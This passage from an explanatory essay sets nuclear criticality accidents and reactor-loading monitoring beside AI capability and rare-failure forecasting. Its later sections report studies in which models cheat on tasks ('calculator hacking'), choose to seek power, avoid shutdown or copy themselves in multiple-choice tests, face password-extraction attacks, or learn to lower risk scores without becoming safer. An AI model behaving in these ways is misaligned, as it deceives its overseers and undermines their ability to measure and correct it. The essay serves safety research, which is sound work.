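Investigators believe the central part was very slightly off centre. As it rose, it caught one or more of the outer rings and lifted them out of place. After the eighth lift, the rings dropped back around it, and k jumped.

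The earlier readings were probably accurate, but they were taken with the assembly's rings out of place. Suppose that k was 0.95 after the eighth lift and that the fallen rings added 0.06. (These figures are illustrative, as nobody knows how large the jump was.) The plot would have shown a comfortable 1/M of 0.05 at that height. A moment later, k would have been 1.01. Because the lift had not moved, the assembly became supercritical without any movement along the plot's horizontal axis.

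Smaller steps would not have prevented this, because the rings could have fallen after a small lift as easily as after a large one. Repeating a step might have helped. If the crew had lowered the central part, raised it to the same height and got a different count, they would have known that something besides the height was changing k. But the rings might have caught the same way every time, and then the counts would have agreed.

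Hidden changes like this caused other accidents. McLaughlin and colleagues describe one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1954, where a neutron-absorbing cylinder came loose and tilted while the crew were slowly adding uranium solution. In 1968, at the same laboratory, an air bubble shifted in a pipe and probably let extra solution into the assembly while nobody was adjusting anything.

The Livermore accident was large, with nearly 4 × 10¹⁷ fissions. About 15 kilograms of uranium burned and another 10 melted. But the crew had put the assembly in a shielded vault, and *Health Physics Following a Nuclear Excursion* reports that the highest dose to any of the four people in the building was 120 millirem, less than most people receive from natural sources in a year.

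### Chelyabinsk-70, 1968: a new material in a familiar assembly

On 5 April 1968, specialists at Chelyabinsk-70, a Soviet weapons laboratory in the Urals, assembled a hollow sphere of enriched uranium inside a thick shell of natural uranium, which reflected neutrons back into the sphere. The shell's lower half sat on a lift, and its upper half hung from an overhead hoist. Two of the specialists stayed into the evening to build the same assembly again, but with the sphere's cavity filled by a polyethylene ball 11 centimetres across.

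Polyethylene is a hydrogen-rich plastic, so it can raise k much as water does. The senior specialist expected the ball to make little difference. He lowered the upper half of the shell with a hand-held control while his colleague guided it with both hands. Just before the half-shell touched the sphere, they saw a flash and felt heat on their faces.

The afternoon's experience applied only to the hollow sphere. Moving half of the shell another centimetre would have taken them further along a curve they already partly knew. Adding the polyethylene ball gave the assembly a different curve, and nobody had measured where it reached zero. The senior specialist treated the ball as a small addition to a known assembly, and afterwards wrote in his log: "The polyethylene contribution exceeded the expected magnitude." A new training method can similarly change an AI developer's curve between two tests.

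Investigators named the starting position of the shell's lower half as the primary cause. Procedure called for it to start 100 millimetres below the position where it would touch the sphere, but the two men had left it where it stood after the daytime assembly, only 30 millimetres below. The larger gap was there to keep the assembly safely subcritical while people worked on it, and it would have allowed for some error about the polyethylene. The wrong estimate was so dangerous because the men had also given up most of that margin.

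The two specialists could not have corrected the mistake once the assembly was critical. The upper half was coming down at about 100 millimetres a second, which raised k by about 40 times the delayed-neutron fraction every second. The assembly went from critical to growing on prompt neutrons alone in a fortieth of a second, while the shell moved 2.5 millimetres. A sensitive instrument might have warned them earlier in the descent, but they had switched it off after the daytime assembly and left it off. The emergency system dropped the lower half and ended the burst, but too late to save either man. The junior specialist died after three days and the senior one after 54.

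McLaughlin and colleagues give the safety rule that the two men ignored: "Every unmeasured system is assumed to be critical." A crew may still build a new assembly, but they must treat it as dangerous until they have measured it, even if the change looks small and they know the old assembly well. In practice, they must start again from a safe distance, with a new reference count and a new plot.

Experimenters cannot always tell that a system is unmeasured. In 1997 an experienced physicist at Sarov, another Russian weapons laboratory, set out to rebuild by hand an assembly from a successful 1972 experiment. He believed he was repeating a measured experiment, but when he took the dimensions from the original logbook, he copied the outer diameter of a copper shell as 265 millimetres instead of 205. A piece of copper slipped from his hand onto the assembly and made it supercritical, and he died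 less than three days later.

### Which check would have caught each fault

*The Technology of Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Thompson and Beckerley, 1964) sorts accidents by cause and groups Jemima and Livermore under experiments that were badly planned or had parts that behaved unexpectedly. The difference between the two matters more to a crew relying on an inverse plot. Plotting the data they already had would have warned the Los Alamos crew, but even a perfect plot would not have warned the crew at Livermore, because their readings came from a different arrangement of the metal. The Livermore crew needed some way to check that the rings were in place.

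At Vinča, the error in the counters would have carried over into even a perfect plot, so the operators needed to test the counters themselves. The specialists at Chelyabinsk-70 had no plot for the assembly they were building, and they could not have gotten one by studying the afternoon's results more carefully. Smaller steps, the usual response to an uncertain prediction, would have helped only at Los Alamos and, if the specialists had taken a count after each step, at Chelyabinsk-70.

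Distance protected people regardless of what caused the accident. The Livermore accident produced about six times as many fissions as the one at Chelyabinsk-70 but injured nobody. The two men at Chelyabinsk-70 were standing 0.5 and 1.7 metres from the assembly, while the operators at Vinča were about four metres from the tank.

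## Dampierre 4, 2001: detectors too far from the fuel that mattered

Power-plant crews also assemble fissile material piece by piece, every time they refuel. In spring 2001, an unscheduled shutdown forced the staff of Dampierre 4, an EDF reactor in France, to empty the core partway through its operating cycle and then put the fuel back in the same arrangement. The core holds 157 assemblies, which are bundles of fuel rods. A machine loads them into the water-filled reactor vessel one at a time, following a numbered list.

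On 2 April the staff recorded step 25 as done although its assembly was still in the fuel building. *Potential risk of a criticality event during refuelling* (Laurioux and Deschamps, 2002) reports that the assembly for step 26 went into the empty place, which shifted the rest of the sequence. At step 139 the machine's operator noticed that the assembly he was handling contained a cluster of control rods, while his sheet called for one without. By then 113 assemblies, the 26th to the 138th, were in the wrong places, and the neutron counters had not alerted anyone.

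The arrangement matters because some assemblies are more reactive than others. Designers spread the most reactive ones among assemblies that have spent years in the reactor, but a shift in the sequence can bring several of them together. That group can become critical by itself, even if the rest of the core is far below the threshold.

Dampierre 4 stayed subcritical partly because its water contained 2,345 parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons. The permitted minimum was 2,000. The fuel had also produced about 2 gigawatt-days of heat per tonne since the cycle began, which had used up some of its uranium-235 and left fission fragments that absorb neutrons. Laurioux and Deschamps, writing for the French nuclear safety institute, concluded that the same mistake could have led to criticality with fresh fuel and boron at the permitted minimum.

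They also asked whether the crew would have had any warning. Two source-range detectors, sensitive counters outside the vessel, monitor the reactor while it is shut down. Both would have given a count rate throughout, but neither would have detected a local rise in reactivity unless the reactive group formed right beside it. The detectors could have revealed criticality only after the power reached 0.1% of the reactor's rated level, which is nearly three megawatts of heat and about the peak power in the Vinča accident. The Vinča counters had saturated, but the Dampierre detectors would have been working normally.

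Laka's *Wrong positioning of fuel assemblies in the reactor vessel during refuelling operations* reports that EDF's own studies also found that the instruments would not have alerted the operators before the reaction started. EDF expected the consequences for people working nearby to be limited, but still proposed raising the event from level 1 to level 2 on INES, the seven-level international scale for nuclear events. The French regulator did so on 1 October 2001. Replying to a member's written question (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 67667*, 2001), the minister blamed poor organisation, weak checks and awkward equipment, and said that all of EDF's nuclear plants had these weaknesses.

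Better checks make a skipped step less likely, but they do not help a crew that has already missed one. Laurioux and Deschamps therefore also called for a neutron measurement that tracks the core's actual reactivity during refuelling.

### How a change in efficiency bends the curve

The count rate depends on more than k:

CR = εS/(1 − k)

Here ε is the detector's efficiency, the share of the core's neutrons that it registers. S is the effect of the source, which depends both on its strength and on how well placed it is to start fission chains. The usual inverse plot assumes that neither changes. If they do, the ratio becomes

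CR₀/CR = (ε₀S₀/εS) × (1 − k)/(1 − k₀)

Loading fuel can change both ε and S. New fuel beside a detector raises its efficiency, and new fuel on the far side of the core lowers it, because the average neutron then starts farther from the detector.

Suppose a core starts at k = 0.80 and each batch of ten assemblies raises k by 0.04, so that the core becomes critical after 50 assemblies. The table shows predictions from two imaginary detectors. The loading moves towards detector 1, whose efficiency doubles by the fourth batch, and away from detector 2, whose efficiency falls to 40% of its starting value. Each prediction comes from a line through the latest two points.

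| Assemblies added | k | Detector 1: efficiency | CR₀/CR | Predicted threshold | Detector 2: efficiency | CR₀/CR | Predicted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.000 | – | 1.00 | 1.000 | – |
| 10 | 0.84 | 1.25 | 0.640 | 28 | 0.85 | 0.941 | 170 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.50 | 0.400 | 37 | 0.70 | 0.857 | 122 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 1.75 | 0.229 | 43 | 0.55 | 0.727 | 86 |
| 40 | 0.96 | 2.00 | 0.100 | 48 | 0.40 | 0.500 | 62 |

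Detector 1's predictions are all too early, which only slows the crew down, but detector 2's are all too late. After the first batch, a crew using detector 2 and following Sandia's half-way rule would load to 90 assemblies, far past the threshold. Even a crew that had cautiously kept to batches of ten would load one assembly too many after reaching 40, because detector 2 would then predict 62 and the rule would let them load half-way there, to 51.

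Both curves still reach zero at 50, because no change in efficiency can cancel an infinite multiplication. But detector 2's curve stays high for most of the loading and then drops steeply, so the crew gets most of the warning at the end.

A change in S has the same effect. A fixed source starts fewer chains if the reactive part of the core moves away from it. Fuel that emits its own neutrons strengthens the source as the crew adds it, so a plain inverse count would have predicted criticality too early at Chicago Pile-1.

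A reactive group far from the detector can produce almost no curve at all. Suppose that a detector registers 100 neutrons a second from nearby fuel, and 0.1 from a distant group whose own k is 0.90. If k in that group rises to 0.99, its contribution grows tenfold, to 1 a second. The total rises from 100.1 to 101, which is less than the random variation in a one-minute count. The group is now ten times closer to critical, and the inverse plot is practically flat. (An AI test that doesn't exercise a dangerous ability can stay flat in the same way.)

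### Six counters in one reactor

The engineers of the Fast Flux Test Facility, a sodium-cooled test reactor at Hanford in Washington State, studied this problem on a mock-up of the core before they loaded any fuel into the reactor. They simulated the planned loading in reverse, removing assemblies from the mock-up while counting neutrons. In *Evaluation of Initial Loading Counting Rate Data from Experiments with the Mock-Up*, Mihalczo, Tillett and Selby (1976) compared a counter at the centre of the core with three in the surrounding shield. The central counter worked very well. The inverse counts from the shield did not change smoothly with the number of assemblies, even after correction for changes in efficiency. Mihalczo and his colleagues recommended an in-core counter for the real start-up, and noted that experience at fast reactors in Britain and France supported this.

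The real loading began in November 1979. *Initial Physics Measurements on FFTF* (Bennett, Daughtry and colleagues, 1980) reports that the crew put three temporary counters in a tube near the core's centre, besides the three permanent ones in the shield, 113 centimetres from the core's axis. The handling machines made it easiest to fill the core one third at a time, so its effective centre kept moving. After loading four initial assemblies, the crew filled the third of the core beside shield counter B, then the one beside C, then the one beside A.

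The count rates below, in neutrons per second, are theirs. The last column comes from extending a line through the inverse counts at 29 and 50 assemblies.

| Counter | 4 assemblies | 29 assemblies | 50 assemblies | Threshold predicted (assemblies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near centre (top) | 15.6 | 165 | 386 | 66 |
| Shield A | 0.81 | 9.26 | 15.8 | 80 |
| Shield B | 1.25 | 50.5 | 85.1 | 81 |
| Shield C | 0.58 | 3.57 | 94.6 | 51 |

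As the crew filled the third of the core beside counter C, C's count rate rose 26-fold, while the central counter's rate slightly more than doubled. Most of C's rise therefore came from fuel being placed next to it. A crew with only counter C would have expected criticality at the next assembly, and a crew with only A or B would have expected it 30 assemblies later.

The control rods were fully inserted for these counts, which kept the reactor subcritical even with its full load of 73 assemblies. So C's prediction was at least 22 assemblies too early. The central counter's prediction was less far off but still too early, probably because assemblies near the edge of the core add less to k than those in the middle. Positioning a detector well removes the largest distortion, but the plot can still curve.

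At this stage the crew relied on advance calculations of how each counter's rate should change, rather than on straight lines. They drew a limit on the plots for the three central counters. If two of the three gave inverse counts below the limit, loading would stop for a safety review. The limit was meant to ensure that one more assembly could not make the reactor critical even with every control rod out, and the readings never crossed it.

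The calculations predicted that the reactor would become critical at 58 assemblies with all rods out. On 9 February 1980, with 59 in place, it became critical before six of its nine rods were fully out, so the forecast was very close. For the last part of the approach, the crew moved only the rods and plotted the average of the three shield counters. With the rods at 31 inches, the plot predicted criticality at 31.3 inches, and the next movement made the reactor critical. Predictions from these counters had earlier differed by 30 assemblies, but they gave a good prediction once the fuel was no longer being moved and the reactor was nearly critical. However, *Neutron and Gamma Characterization Within the FFTF Reactor Cavity* (Bunch, Carter and colleagues, 1980) mentions that another set of detectors, outside the reactor vessel, "did not respond as anticipated" during this first approach.

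### Correcting the readings by calculation

If physicists can calculate how ε and S change, they can take the bend out of the curve. One way to do this is modified source multiplication. As Taggart (1988) explains it, the method compares the count in the arrangement of interest with the count in a reference arrangement that is subcritical by a known amount, and multiplies by a calculated correction factor, f:

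1 − k = (1 − k₀) × (CR₀/CR) × f, where f = εS/(ε₀S₀)

In the example above, detector 2's inverse count ratio at 40 assemblies was 0.5, and its efficiency had fallen to 0.4 of the reference value. Multiplying the reference 1 − k of 0.2 by these two factors gives 0.04, so k is 0.96, which is correct. With this correction at every step, detector 2 would predict criticality at 50 assemblies from the first batch onwards.

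Operators can find the reference value by bringing the reactor almost to criticality, dropping a control rod, and calculating from the fall in the neutron level how far below critical the reactor is. Mihalczo, Mathis and Paré (1976), in *Reactivity Surveillance Experiments with the Engineering Mock-Up Core of the Fast Flux*, tested this method in the same mock-up. With this calibration, they judged the shield counters adequate for monitoring refuelling, although the counters had proved inadequate for a first start-up in the loading experiment. The two results are compatible because refuelling changes only a few assemblies in an already measured core, whereas a first loading builds the core from almost nothing and needs corrections that are much larger and harder to calculate.

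Kaiser (1975), in *Evaluation of Detector-Efficiency and Source-Worth Corrections for Subcritical Reactivity Measurements*, also found that corrections carry over best between similar cores. In a plutonium-fuelled test assembly, calculations for one or two control-rod patterns were enough to extrapolate accurately to similar patterns.

Westinghouse, an American reactor supplier, developed a related method called the spatially corrected inverse count rate. In its patent application, *Subcritical reactivity measurement method*, Chao, Hill and colleagues (2004) point out that the inverse plot would be straight if the core were a single point, but bends because the core has a size and shape. They calculate the fraction of neutrons from each assembly that reaches the detector, add up the contributions, and derive a factor that straightens the plot. They report that this works even at a k of about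 0.92, where an uncorrected line can be badly wrong.

The calculation depends on where each assembly is. Suppose the crew in the example has loaded some fuel in the wrong places, further from detector 2 than planned, so that the detector's true efficiency is 0.2 of the reference value. The physicists, working from the planned layout, still use 0.4. From the same inverse count ratio of 0.5 they calculate a k of 0.96, but the real k is 0.98. The corrected plot would look reasonable, but the reactor would be twice as close to critical as the plot indicated. At Dampierre, any correction based on the loading list would have assumed the wrong core layout from step 25 onwards.

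Westinghouse had a version of this problem. It had used its method after refuelling to test whether the core behaved as designed, but in April 2012 it told the US regulator that it would stop until it had resolved some deficiencies (Gresham, 2017, *Submittal of Executive Summary for Topical Report WCAP-16260, Revision 2*). Slides for a later meeting call the original application "flawed" because it might not detect anomalies (Gresham, 2017, *Pre-Submittal Meeting Package for Topical Report WCAP-16260, Revision 2*). The company keeps the details confidential, but the patent suggests a possible cause. The correction factor contains the k that designers predicted for the core, so multiplying the measurements by this factor mixes the prediction into the data meant to test it.

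In the revised method, operators leave the measured ratio uncorrected and compare it with a separately calculated one. Westinghouse argues in *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2018) that errors in the calculation will now show up as a difference between the two ratios. The regulator issued its final safety evaluation in April 2019, according to Westinghouse's *Transmittal of the NRC Approved Versions* (2019).

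Dampierre adopted a similar comparison for refuelling. Inspectors reviewed the plant's use of a predicted count rate, its alarm settings and its instructions for abnormal readings in December 2002. The regulator, ASN, asked for no corrections in its follow-up letter, *Contrôle des installations nucléaires de base* (2003). Comparing measured and predicted count rates can reveal a misplaced assembly near a detector. It would be little help in detecting the distant group in the earlier example, where the crew would expect 100.1 counts a second and measure 101. They would need a counter close to that group, like the temporary ones at the centre of the Fast Flux Test Facility.

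## AI forecasts from small to large that have held: GPT-4's loss and rare model behaviours

Shortly after OpenAI started training GPT-4, it predicted the model's final loss. The forecast, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), turned out to be very accurate. OpenAI based it on smaller models trained in the same way, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, and used no partial results from GPT-4's own run. Fermi's group similarly made its forecast from small test columns, before the pile itself gave any readings.

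OpenAI had a practical reason for wanting a forecast. A developer can train a small model many times to find good settings, but not one of GPT-4's size, so OpenAI needed a training method that behaved predictably as models grew. It measured loss on its own internal program code, which it had kept out of the training data, and fitted this formula:

L(C) = aC^b + c

This is the scaling law from the first section with different letters. The constant c is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. The constant a is the gap between the loss and the floor at one unit of compute. The exponent b is negative and determines how fast the gap shrinks, because each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gap by 10^b.

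Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives a straight line:

log(L − c) = log a + b log C

Like a reactor crew, the developer transforms a curve into a line and extends it. The crew knows from theory that its line ends at zero, but the developer has to estimate c from the same readings as a and b.

Here is a forecast with invented numbers. Three small models use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and finish with losses of 2.00, 1.80 and 1.64. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.16, which is 0.8 times as much. If every further tenfold increase also achieves 0.8 times as much as the one before, the remaining reductions add up to 0.64, which puts the floor at 1.00. The gap at one unit was 1.00, so a is 1.00, and b is log₁₀(0.8), or about −0.097. For a model with a million units, 10,000 times as many as the largest so far, the forecast is

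L = 1.00 + 0.8⁶ = 1.26

Now suppose that the third model had finished at 1.65 instead of 1.64. The ratio would be 0.75, the floor 1.20 and the forecast 1.34, so a change of 0.01 in one reading moves the forecast by 0.08. Real forecasts are steadier because they use more runs, but *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the same weakness: uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further the line extends, and uncertainty about the floor adds further error.

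OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's training compute, and its charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Outsiders can see that GPT-4's point lies on the curve, but they can't repeat the calculation.

### The coding problems OpenAI left out

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's ability to solve Python programming problems from a set called HumanEval. The measure was the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work. The small models used for this forecast had up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

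Before fitting, OpenAI took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged over the problems and reversed the sign. The result roughly followed a power law:

−mean log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Here α and k are positive constants. The left side is large when a model nearly always fails and zero when it always succeeds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model with a thousandth of the final compute has a typical pass rate of 10%, which makes the left side 2.30. If each tenfold increase in compute has been multiplying the left side by 0.7, three more such increases would bring it to 0.79, a typical pass rate of about 45%.

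A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, and very low pass rates take too many attempts to measure. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. The forecast for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI plotted, was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

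The omission is serious for anyone who wants a warning of new dangers, because a dangerous ability that small models lack entirely would look just like the problems that OpenAI had to leave out. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) has a similar gap. It predicts test accuracy directly from compute, for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit, with an average error of less than three percentage points. But the fit leaves out every run that scored less than five points above random guessing, because those scores are too noisy.

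More attempts per problem can make a weak ability measurable. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests a version of OpenAI's formula that counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts works, and adds a floor for errors that more compute would not remove. This floor nearly disappears with about a hundred attempts per problem. If an ability never appears in a hundred or even a thousand attempts, the developer still has no successes to fit a curve to.

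A task called Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on the task, but GPT-4 reversed this trend. OpenAI gave this as an example of an ability that remains hard to predict.

### How well loss forecasts hold now

Open projects have since made forecasts that outsiders can check. The model card for Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* reports a forecast, registered in advance, for a model with 25 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 1/300 of the compute of the training run.

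Forecast accuracy depended heavily on the choice of formula. *Meta Models* (2026) reuses Marin's runs to compare methods on seven larger runs left out of every fit. The Marin team's own forecasts missed by 0.018 on average. A plain fit of the Chinchilla formula, a widely used scaling law that treats model size and amount of data separately, missed by 0.149, about eight times as much. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also finds that this formula predicts worse as the gap in compute widens. A straight-looking fit to small models is therefore weak evidence unless the developer knows that the same procedure has predicted larger models before.

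More recently, *Universal scaling law* (2026) extrapolated about 130-fold in compute to estimate the final loss of Microsoft's 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2, and came within 0.3%. However, the fit included three readings from the first 23% of MAI-Base-2's own training. Such readings improve a prediction, as they did at Chicago Pile-1, but a developer can take them only after the big run has begun.

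These forecasts all assume that the large model has the same recipe as the small ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the same formula as OpenAI, shows how developers measure a change of recipe. They estimate how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the new recipe's loss. If the old recipe would have needed three units of compute and the new one used two, the change is worth a factor of 1.5 in compute. The developer has to measure the new recipe's curve at several sizes.

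The small runs' data also have to match the final run's. Beam's developers planned to show their final model some sources many times, so they repeated those sources about as often in the small runs. *InfoLaw* (2026) finds that when training repeats data of mixed quality, the usual power law predicts a lower loss than larger models achieve. If danger rose as loss fell, such a forecast would place the dangerous threshold too early.

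### Reinforcement learning is harder to predict

The forecasts so far cover pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Much of recent models' ability in mathematics and programming comes from this stage.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate on problems held back from training:

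R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of processor time closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. That forecast covered only a twofold increase in compute, whereas OpenAI's loss forecast covered a 10,000-fold increase.

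The curve also depends heavily on details of the training setup. Khatri and colleagues found that some training methods became unstable in longer runs, and that methods that looked better early could end up worse. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds that developers can't identify the ceiling reliably until a run is long enough to approach it.

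*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar range. Its forecasts are reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and vary more in coding and planning. There may be no general law. A model in reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts, so its training data change as it improves. Partly for this reason, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues against expecting a scaling law for every environment.

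### Nothing on the loss curve marks the danger

As the first section explained, a loss curve has no equivalent of the reactor plot's zero point. Microsoft's fitted curve for MAI-Base-2, as *Universal scaling law* gives it, is an example:

L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428(C/10²²)^(−0.177)

The table applies this formula to four amounts of compute. The values for the larger amounts show the shape of the curve and are not forecasts for real models.

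| Training compute (calculations) | Loss | Gap above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1.124 | 0.428 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.885 | 0.189 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.780 | 0.084 |
| 10²⁸ | 0.733 | 0.037 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute shrinks the gap by a constant factor, and no row shows a qualitative change from the one above it. No finite amount of compute reaches the floor, so the floor is not a threshold either.

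Suppose somebody knew that the dangerous level was a loss of 0.80. The formula would put the threshold at about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. A 0.3% error in the forecast loss would move this by only about 13%, which is a smaller error than many reactor crews manage early in a loading. But if the dangerous level were 0.79, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. The main weakness of the method is that nobody knows which loss is dangerous. Companies define their capability thresholds by what a model can do, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that average loss is not enough to predict the scores on every task.

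### How to forecast a response nobody has seen

Some forecasts are based on measurements of the dangerous behaviour itself. Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send billions a day, so a rare failure can go unnoticed until release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use tests on a small number of queries to predict the worst case among many more.

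Their method works because a language model picks its words partly at random. The same query may get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Testers can't see this from one safe answer, but they can estimate p, the probability of a harmful answer, for each query. The direct way is to sample many answers and count the harmful ones, which takes a lot of compute. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose one specific harmful sentence and calculated the probability that the model would produce it. This takes a single pass through the model, but it misses answers that give the same information in other words. They also measured the probability of one key word in that sentence, given the words before it.

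The next step is to see how the highest values grow as the number of queries rises. Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

They then plot the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods, shows that the maxima of many distributions approach one of three forms. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the plot becomes a straight line among the highest scores. They fit a line through the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

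The line means that −log p for the worst query falls as a power law in the number of queries. OpenAI's coding forecast had the same form, with compute in place of queries. In the invented example below, −log₁₀ p halves with every tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p for the worst query | Chance of a harmful answer to it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
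| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly get only safe answers. But the line predicts that 100,000 queries will include one that gets a harmful answer 10% of the time.

Besides the risk from the worst query, Jones and colleagues forecast the chance that at least one of many queries gets a harmful answer, which can be high even when the risk from each query is low. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. They also forecast the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen level.

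### How close the forecasts came

In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries to draw out information about each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. The tests, run on four of Anthropic's Claude models, used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts of the combined risk extended to 500,000 queries.

The predicted probability p for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny, so missing by a large factor could still be a small absolute error. Forecasts based on larger tests were more accurate.

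The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. These are late-side errors, because a developer would expect the behaviour to take more queries to appear than it really does. Fitting a line to the highest scores made such errors less common than fitting a bell curve to all the scores, a simpler method that was too low 72% of the time.

In a smaller check, Jones and colleagues sampled answers and counted those that contained the key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's p would exceed one half. In another experiment, they gave a Claude model instructions about its role, such as health assistant, and then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 where no instruction in the test had led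 the model to prefer the bad option. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does in real work.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. A line through ten points depends heavily on which queries were in the test. The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand queries to a billion requires six. Most importantly, they drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, but real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail.

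### Later tests with real prompts

The method worked less well on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real users' prompts labelled as toxic in a public dataset, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

One explanation is that a small test can miss a whole kind of query. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, a model had to keep a password secret, and optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The line fitted to the small test then described only the ordinary prompts, much as the detectors at Dampierre would have registered mainly the fuel near them. Jones and colleagues had also generated all the queries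 on a topic from one set of instructions, which probably made those queries more alike than real users' prompts.

To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model until its failures follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment. A version meant to change the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. They warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, so developers should also check it with measurements not used in training.

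Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate p with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting. They sample from a copy of the model altered to give harmful answers more readily, then correct for the alteration. If the copy produces an answer a thousand times as often as the original, that answer counts as a thousandth of one. They also found that harmlessly rewording a query can change p by several orders of magnitude.

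Their forecasts for unseen queries were accurate, but the forecasting task was fairly easy. They took 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions and randomly put 30% of them in a test set and 70% in a deployment set. The deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set, and nearly every question in it had other rewordings in the test set.

OpenAI has tried to make testing more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. They used the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies as forecasts for the released model, and these were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7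 cases per 100,000 replies but occurred at a rate of 35.2, mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the model's working conditions well enough. Assuming the previous model's rates was about as accurate overall, though the simulation was better for most behaviours whose rates had changed substantially. Because the method relies on counting failures, it provides little information about one that occurs once in a hundred million replies. Williams and colleagues leave such rare risks to other tests.

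### Counting queries to a finished model

Jones and colleagues vary the number of queries and keep the model fixed. Their method avoids two of the difficulties with scaling laws. No change in the training recipe can shift the curve partway, and the quantity measured is the probability of the harmful behaviour, so a developer can decide in advance which value is unacceptable.

It also means that the line predicts how an existing model will behave as more people use it. It can't predict the abilities of the next model. If a model lacks the knowledge to answer a dangerous question correctly, p will be low however many people ask, and a low p doesn't show whether a successor trained with ten times the compute will have that knowledge. The developer has to train the successor, measure it and draw a new line.

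For a finished model, though, a developer could use the line much as a reactor crew does. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring p during a release to forecast how much longer it can continue at low risk. In the invented example above, a developer who wanted to stop before any query reached a 1 in 10 chance would expect to reach that limit at 100,000 queries. Under Sandia's half-way rule, the developer could allow about 50,000 queries before measuring again. This works only while the developer can still withdraw the model, which is impossible once people have downloaded its weights.

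## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

When OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding ability, it had to leave out any problem that one of its small models had never solved. Many abilities are like those problems in that small models fail and then a larger model does well. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

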